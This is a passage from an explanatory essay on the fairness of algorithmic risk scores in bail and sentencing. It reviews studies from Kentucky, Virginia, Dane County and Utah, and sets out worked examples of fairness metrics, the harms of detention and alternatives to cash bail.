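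To measure the loss of accuracy, the article compares ordinary models with fairer versions, using rearrest within two years as the outcome. Going by the definitions in its conclusion, the version with demographic parity equalised the groups by rating nearly everyone low risk (607 of 621 Black people and 614 of 623 others). Its ratings were correct for 59 per cent of Black people, down from 73 per cent, and 72 per cent of others, down from 76 per cent.

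The version meant to equalise error rates is more useful. It was correct for 74 per cent of Black people and 78 per cent of others, almost the same as under the ordinary model. Among people with no new arrest, it rated 8 per cent of Black people and 3 per cent of others high risk, compared with 27 and 10 per cent under the ordinary model. But it also rated 261 people who were later rearrested as low risk, up from 151. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which the total number of mistakes doesn't measure.

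Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that rearrests are a biased measure of crime, so a model that predicts rearrests less accurately does not necessarily predict crime less accurately. They are right, and the example based on Blum and Stangl's theorem shows how this can happen. But they would also have to show that it does happen in Broward County, which requires knowing how biased the arrests there are. They acknowledge that a constraint could overcorrect.

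The reply is least convincing for violent crime, where the evidence of unequal enforcement is weaker. Mayson reports that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated in 2017 that equalising false positive rates in Broward County would increase violent crime by 7 per cent.

### Perfect records of an unequal past

All these remedies treat bad records as the problem, but Mayson's main thesis is that better records would not be enough. All prediction relies on the future resembling the past, so if one racial group committed a given crime more often in the past, an accurate forecast will give its members higher scores. This would be true even if police had recorded every crime and identified the right offender, and it applies to a judge's intuition as much as to a statistical model.

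Mayson traces such differences in offending to poverty and segregation, so one can reply that the injustice is in the world and the score only reflects it. If the tool scored people on what they had done and not on where they lived, two people with the same history of crime would get the same score whatever their race, and the score would not be biased in the sceptical argument's sense.

Hiding the difference would also harm people. Most violent crime involves a victim and an offender of the same race, so if a tool misses more crimes by Black people, most of the additional victims will be Black. Mayson describes a study of juvenile offenders in which Richard Berk adjusted the data so that a model would predict violent rearrests at the same rate for both races. The model then missed 92 per cent of violent rearrests among White juveniles and 98 per cent among Black ones.

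Mayson accepts most of this reply and opposes altering accurate scores to make them equal. But a risk score is a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes, and it does not determine how a court should respond. If a man's risk is high because he has no job and nowhere to live, the same score could be a reason to detain him or to help him find work and housing. Mayson thinks courts should choose support over detention whenever they can.

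## What fairness metrics leave out about harm

A false positive rate measures how often people get the wrong label. It leaves out what officials did with the label, how severe the sanction was, and what would have happened to them without the tool. Two programmes can therefore have the same rate and do very different amounts of harm.

A false positive rate measures how often a tool wrongly labels people high risk, but not how much the label harms them. Suppose two programmes use a tool that wrongly labels 300 of 1,000 harmless defendants high risk, a false positive rate of 30 per cent. In the first programme, a clerk phones those 300 people the day before court, which takes a few minutes of each person's time. In the second, a judge sets bail that they cannot afford. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, a Kentucky defendant who could not pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent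 83 days in jail before his trial. If the 300 people in the second programme each spent as long in jail, they would lose a total of 24,900 days, or about 68 years.

Detention does harm beyond the days lost. As McKay notes, even a few days in jail can cause people to lose their jobs and can traumatise their families. People in jail are also more likely to plead guilty, so detention raises the chance of a conviction.

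### From a score to a sanction

Under the bail tool that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013, one point could move a defendant from moderate to high risk. The tool gave defendants 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 points each for a past misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a verified local address. Someone with all four had 13 points and counted as moderate risk, but also lacking a verified means of support raised the total to 14, which counted as high risk. Judges saw the category but not the points. From June 2011, state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, so a defendant could lose that recommendation for lack of a verified means of support.

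Judges could ignore the recommendation, and practice varied by county. In 2018, 17 per cent of defendants in Boyd County were released without having to pay, compared with 65 per cent in neighbouring Lawrence County, according to *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal.

For the harmless members of a group, the average harm from detention is

*H* × [FPR × *d*ₕ + (1 − FPR) × *d*ₗ]

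Here *H* is the harm of one detention, and judges detain a share *d*ₕ of harmless people with a high-risk label and a share *d*ₗ of those with a low-risk label. Suppose the false positive rate is 30 per cent for both Black and White defendants, and judges release everyone with a low-risk label. If they detain 80 per cent of the harmless Black defendants with a high-risk label and 50 per cent of the White ones, the harm is unequal despite the equal false positive rates, because 24 in every 100 harmless Black defendants go to jail, compared with 15 in every 100 White ones.

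That still does not show that the tool made things worse. If the same judges would have detained 30 harmless Black defendants and 15 White ones without it, the tool reduced both the number of people harmed and the racial gap. An evaluation has to compare decisions made with and without the tool.

Error rates also cover only people whom the police have arrested. The Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice* reports that in Dane County, Wisconsin, Black people were 5 per cent of the population but 44 per cent of referrals to pretrial services between 2018 and 2020. Black residents were therefore referred at about 15 times the rate of other residents. If a tool wrongly labelled the same share of each group's referrals as high-risk, Black residents would also receive about 15 times as many wrong labels per head. A neighbourhood could lose many workers and parents to jail even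 if the tool's error rates were equal across groups.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to decide which nonviolent felony offenders could avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative punishment. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternatives.

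Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing changes in sentencing for offenders who were eligible for a score with changes for those who were not. Low scorers got shorter sentences and high scorers got longer ones, and total incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

This is partly because judges had goals besides preventing crime. Young people tend to have high risk scores, but judges often see youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

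In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores had widened racial disparities across the state, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, both because Black defendants had higher scores and because judges sentenced them more harshly than White defendants with the same score. An audit of the scores alone would miss the second cause.

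Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study, of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The study found that the recommendations made low-risk offenders considerably more likely to avoid incarceration, but that judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, because Stevenson and Doleac also found more leniency for low scorers, but harsher sentences for high scorers cancelled it out.

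### Bail in Kentucky

In June 2011, a Kentucky law introduced a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could already see each defendant's risk category, so researchers could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In the months before the law, 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 per cent of these. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it, before and after the law. The recommendation made release without money bail 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points more likely for defendants just below the cutoff, a relative increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

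The effect was clear even when the category gave judges no new information. For defendants with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66 per cent. Albright suggests that the law let judges share the blame with the legislature if someone they released committed a crime. Stevenson and Doleac offer a similar explanation for what happened in Virginia, which introduced a separate risk tool to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Average sentences for sex offenders fell instead, possibly because a low score protected lenient judges from criticism.

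Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million Kentucky cases and found a large change in how judges set bail, with fewer demands for money, but only a small increase in releases from jail. According to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the risk assessment tool, but it rose by 4.

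The racial gap came partly from how judges responded to the recommendation. According to The Intercept (2020), Albright found in an earlier paper, from 2019, that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the site that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for White defendants and as a warning for Black ones. A score can therefore have the same statistical meaning for both groups and still lead judges to treat them differently.

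### Two randomised trials of the PSA

The strongest evidence on the PSA comes from randomized trials. In Dane County, court officials received the tool's scores and recommendation for a randomly chosen half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results after a two-year follow-up. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, officials released 45 per cent without bail when they had the PSA and 58 per cent when they did not. Most of the difference came from officials setting bail of $500 or less more often when they had the PSA.

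These changes had no measurable effect on the outcomes the county hoped to improve. Twenty-eight per cent of defendants in the PSA group and 27 per cent in the other group had new criminal activity. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. There was therefore no evidence that the PSA reduced racial disparities, as some hoped, or widened them, as others feared, though this does not prove that it had no effect on them.

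Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to prevent little misconduct. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants, so a better prediction could not have improved the outcome for the other 95 per cent.

A second trial, in four Utah counties, had a different result. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests in which judges made the first bail decision from documents, without a hearing. Their figures can be set beside those for 1,891 first arrests in Dane County that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed from the trial's interim data:

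| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends release without bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judges release without bail, not having seen the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Judges release without bail, having seen the PSA | 74% | 24% |

The PSA recommended release about equally often in Utah and Dane County, but it was more lenient than the judges in Utah and harsher than those in Dane County. Utah judges released more defendants when they saw the PSA. Determining whether the PSA harms defendants therefore requires knowing what local judges do without it. The main Utah results combine all defendants, so they do not show whether Black and White defendants benefited equally.

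Other evidence on race is mixed. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* reviews 21 articles on 13 tools. More than a third of the articles found that a tool had helped reduce racial or ethnic disparities, but most of the studies used weak methods.

### Algorithms compared with judges

If judges make worse mistakes than a biased tool, abandoning the tool could increase harm. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three other researchers compared judges with an algorithm in a simulation of bail decisions in New York City. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the simulation suggested that letting the algorithm decide whom to detain could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without putting more people in jail, and also reduce racial disparities.

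Such a simulation has to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The New York researchers did this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. A bigger difficulty is that the simulated algorithm replaces the judge, whereas real tools advise one. Stevenson and Doleac also think such studies overestimate judges' mistakes, because a judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that the defendant's youth mattered more.

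The Dane County trial lets researchers compare judges' mistakes with and without the PSA, and the comparison does not depend on differences between judges. The judge saw the PSA in randomly chosen cases, so both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would offend if released. If fewer released defendants offend in one half, the judge must have set bail there for more of the people who would have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison and found no significant difference overall, among White defendants, or among non-White defendants.

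The PSA's performance on its own can be estimated only as a range, because it never made the decisions itself. Even so, it would clearly have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' own decisions did, especially for non-White defendants. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when given the same information, though newer models might do better.

Which system does less harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, but an ordinary error count treats them all as equally harmful. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer judges to the PSA alone as long as an unnecessary bail order is at least 0.35 times as harmful as wrongly releasing someone without bail. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the unnecessary bail order must be at least 1.63 times as harmful.

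The New York and Dane County results do not necessarily conflict. The New York researchers simulated their own algorithm on local data, while the PSA is a simple points system that courts use across the country. The judges may also have differed. Neither result supports a general claim that algorithms are fairer than judges, or that judges are fairer than algorithms.

To measure discrimination by New York's bail judges, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull compared the release rates of Black and White defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They found that about two-thirds of the overall gap in release rates remained, partly because of racial bias and partly because judges used race as a guide to risk.

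Their measure is close to error rate balance applied to judges, so a judge who uses the same threshold for everyone could fail it. It also relies on recorded misconduct. The unequal error rates found in COMPAS are open to the same objections, so it is hard to justify accepting one result as evidence of bias and dismissing the other.

### When a fairness rule hurts the group it protects

Equalising a metric can leave a disadvantaged group worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analysed this with a model of bank lending in which each decision changes the borrower's future credit score. A group's average score changes by

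Δ*μ* = Σ *π*(*x*) *τ*(*x*) Δ(*x*)

where *π*(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, *τ*(*x*) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(*x*) is the average change in their scores after borrowing.

If repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, borrowing raises their score on average only when their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. If the bank gains $1 for each repaid loan and loses $4 for each default, it expects to profit only from lending to people whose chance of repaying is above 80 per cent.

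Group A has 100 people. Twenty have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 per cent chance and 60 have a 20 per cent chance. Group B has 1,000 people, of whom 600 have a 90 per cent chance and 400 have a 50 per cent chance. Left alone, the bank lends to 20 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. Two fairness rules would change its lending to group A as follows:

| Rule | Loans to group A | Repaid | Defaults | Change in group A's average score |
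|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| Lend to the same share of people who would repay | 40 | 32 | 8 | +12 |
| Lend to the same share of each group | 60 | 36 | 24 | −9 |

To satisfy the last rule, demographic parity, the bank lends to more people in group A, because lending to fewer people in the much larger group B would cost it more. Twenty of the new borrowers have only a 20 per cent chance of repaying, and their defaults outweigh everyone else's gains. Equal opportunity, the rule in the middle row, helps group A here. But Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score, depending on the distribution of scores.

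Errors in the scores can change the result. If the 60 people whom the bank rates at 20 per cent really have a 70 per cent chance of repaying, demographic parity raises the group's average by 13.5 points. Liu and colleagues find that fairness rules are less likely to do harm when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group's chance of repaying. A rule that would do harm with accurate records might therefore help when the records are biased, so it is hard to judge a rule without knowing how accurate the records are.

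The lending results do not apply directly to bail, because someone refused a loan is no worse off in the basic model, while a defendant refused release goes to jail. Liu and colleagues explain how to add the harm of refusal to the formula. With that harm included, releasing more people could benefit a group even if police later rearrested some of them and their records got worse.

For bail, the more obvious danger is that a court achieves equality by detaining more people. In the earlier example of two groups with correct scores, the court could equalise the false positive rates by detaining 31 more low-risk people in group 2. About 28 of them would have stayed out of trouble, and nobody in group 1 would spend less time in jail.

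### Counting costs and benefits

Corbett-Davies and Goel would judge decisions by their consequences and apply a single risk threshold that reflects the costs and benefits of detention. But a risk score estimates only what will happen if the court does nothing, and the benefit of detention or bail depends on how much it changes that outcome.

Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" to fill this gap. They divide defendants into four types: those who would not be arrested again with or without cash bail, those who would be arrested again only without it, those who would be arrested again only with it, and those who would be arrested again either way. An ordinary risk score cannot separate the second type from the fourth, since both would be arrested again if released without cash bail.

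In the simplest version, let a new crime have a cost of 1 and let cash bail have a cost of *c*. If *p*₀ is the chance of a crime without bail and *p*₁ is the chance with it, bail is worthwhile only if

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *c*

Suppose bail reduces a defendant's risk of committing a crime from 40 to 35 per cent. That is a reduction of 5 percentage points, so bail is worthwhile only if it does less than a twentieth of the harm of the crime. A court that looked only at the 40 per cent risk score would in effect assume that bail prevents every crime, and would accept up to eight times as much harm. The 5 per cent estimate from Dane County suggests the example is realistic.

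Other kinds of help may do more than bail to get defendants back to court. The Bail Project's site manager in Kentucky told The Intercept that homeless clients returned to court with the organisation's assistance. A tool that counts a missing address as a sign of risk does not measure whether such help would work.

The main objection is that someone has to put numbers on very different kinds of harm. In the Utah trial, whether judges did better with the PSA or without it depended on how heavily Imai and colleagues weighted the harms of bail, new crimes and unnecessary restrictions. The more weight they gave to the harm of bail, the better the PSA generally looked, because it led judges to release more people. A legislature and a defendant might reasonably choose different weights.

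Estimating the effects of bail is also difficult, because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without it. Imai and colleagues had better data than most courts have, including the documents that the judges read. If arrests are the only record of crime, the calculation also counts a larger share of the crimes committed by heavily policed people than of those committed by others. Finally, a policy can have the best total result and still place most of the harm on one racial group. Corbett-Davies and Goel's exception for decisions with wide effects does not specify how much weight those effects should get.

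### Equal chances for people with equal claims

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, focus on how harm is distributed. Their principle, that people with equal claims should have equal prospects whatever their group, has three parts: *J*, the feature that justifies treating people differently; *G*, a person's social group; and *U*, the benefit or harm that the person receives. It requires

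P(*U* | *J*, *G* = *a*) = P(*U* | *J*, *G* = *b*)

Depending on the moral assumptions, this can mean equal error rates, predictive parity or neither.

Including *U* matters because the same sanction can hurt some people more than others. Suppose a court wrongly detains 20 per cent of harmless defendants in each of two groups. People in the first group usually have salaried jobs and lose two weeks' pay, while people in the second have casual jobs and lose ten. Averaged over all harmless defendants, the loss is 0.4 weeks' pay in the first group and two weeks' pay in the second. The false positive rates are equal, but if being harmless gives people an equal claim to be left alone, the court treats the second group unfairly.

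Applying the principle requires agreement on *J*, which Loi and colleagues leave to other theories of justice. If *J* is future conduct, a court cannot observe it when it decides, and arrest records may misstate it afterwards. The principle also allows prospects that are equally bad for every group. A court that jailed half of all harmless people in every group, with the same harm to each, would satisfy it.

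### Changing the sanction or the institution

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that people debating fairness metrics treat the decision as fixed and consider only how to distribute its errors. He would also ask whether the decision has to be so harmful, and what social conditions put one group at greater risk of an unfavourable score. Unequal error rates would matter much less if a high-risk label led to a phone call or housing instead of jail.

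Harris County, Texas, overhauled its bail rules for misdemeanours. In 2015, more than 85 per cent of people arrested for misdemeanours had a cash bond, and more than 60 per cent stayed in jail until their cases ended. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety* reports that these shares later fell to about 14 and 10 per cent. Convictions also fell, and the county saved tens of millions of dollars. A more accurate risk score could hardly have reduced wrongful detention as much under the old bail rules.

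A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the new rules caused all these changes. Less detention also does not necessarily mean less inequality, since New Jersey's jail population roughly halved but remained more than half Black. Under Green's approach, a court must still decide what to do about people accused of serious violence, for whom a phone call may not be enough.

An institution can reform without giving up risk tools. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA along with other changes to its bail policy, and released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. It is difficult to say how much of this was due to the tool, which a county needs to know when deciding whether to buy or keep one.

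Milder sanctions may also increase crime more in some settings than in others. The Dane County trial suggests that bail prevents little crime, so courts there could probably use less of it at low risk to the public. But in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Shorter sentences there would spare some people harm but lead to more crimes against others.
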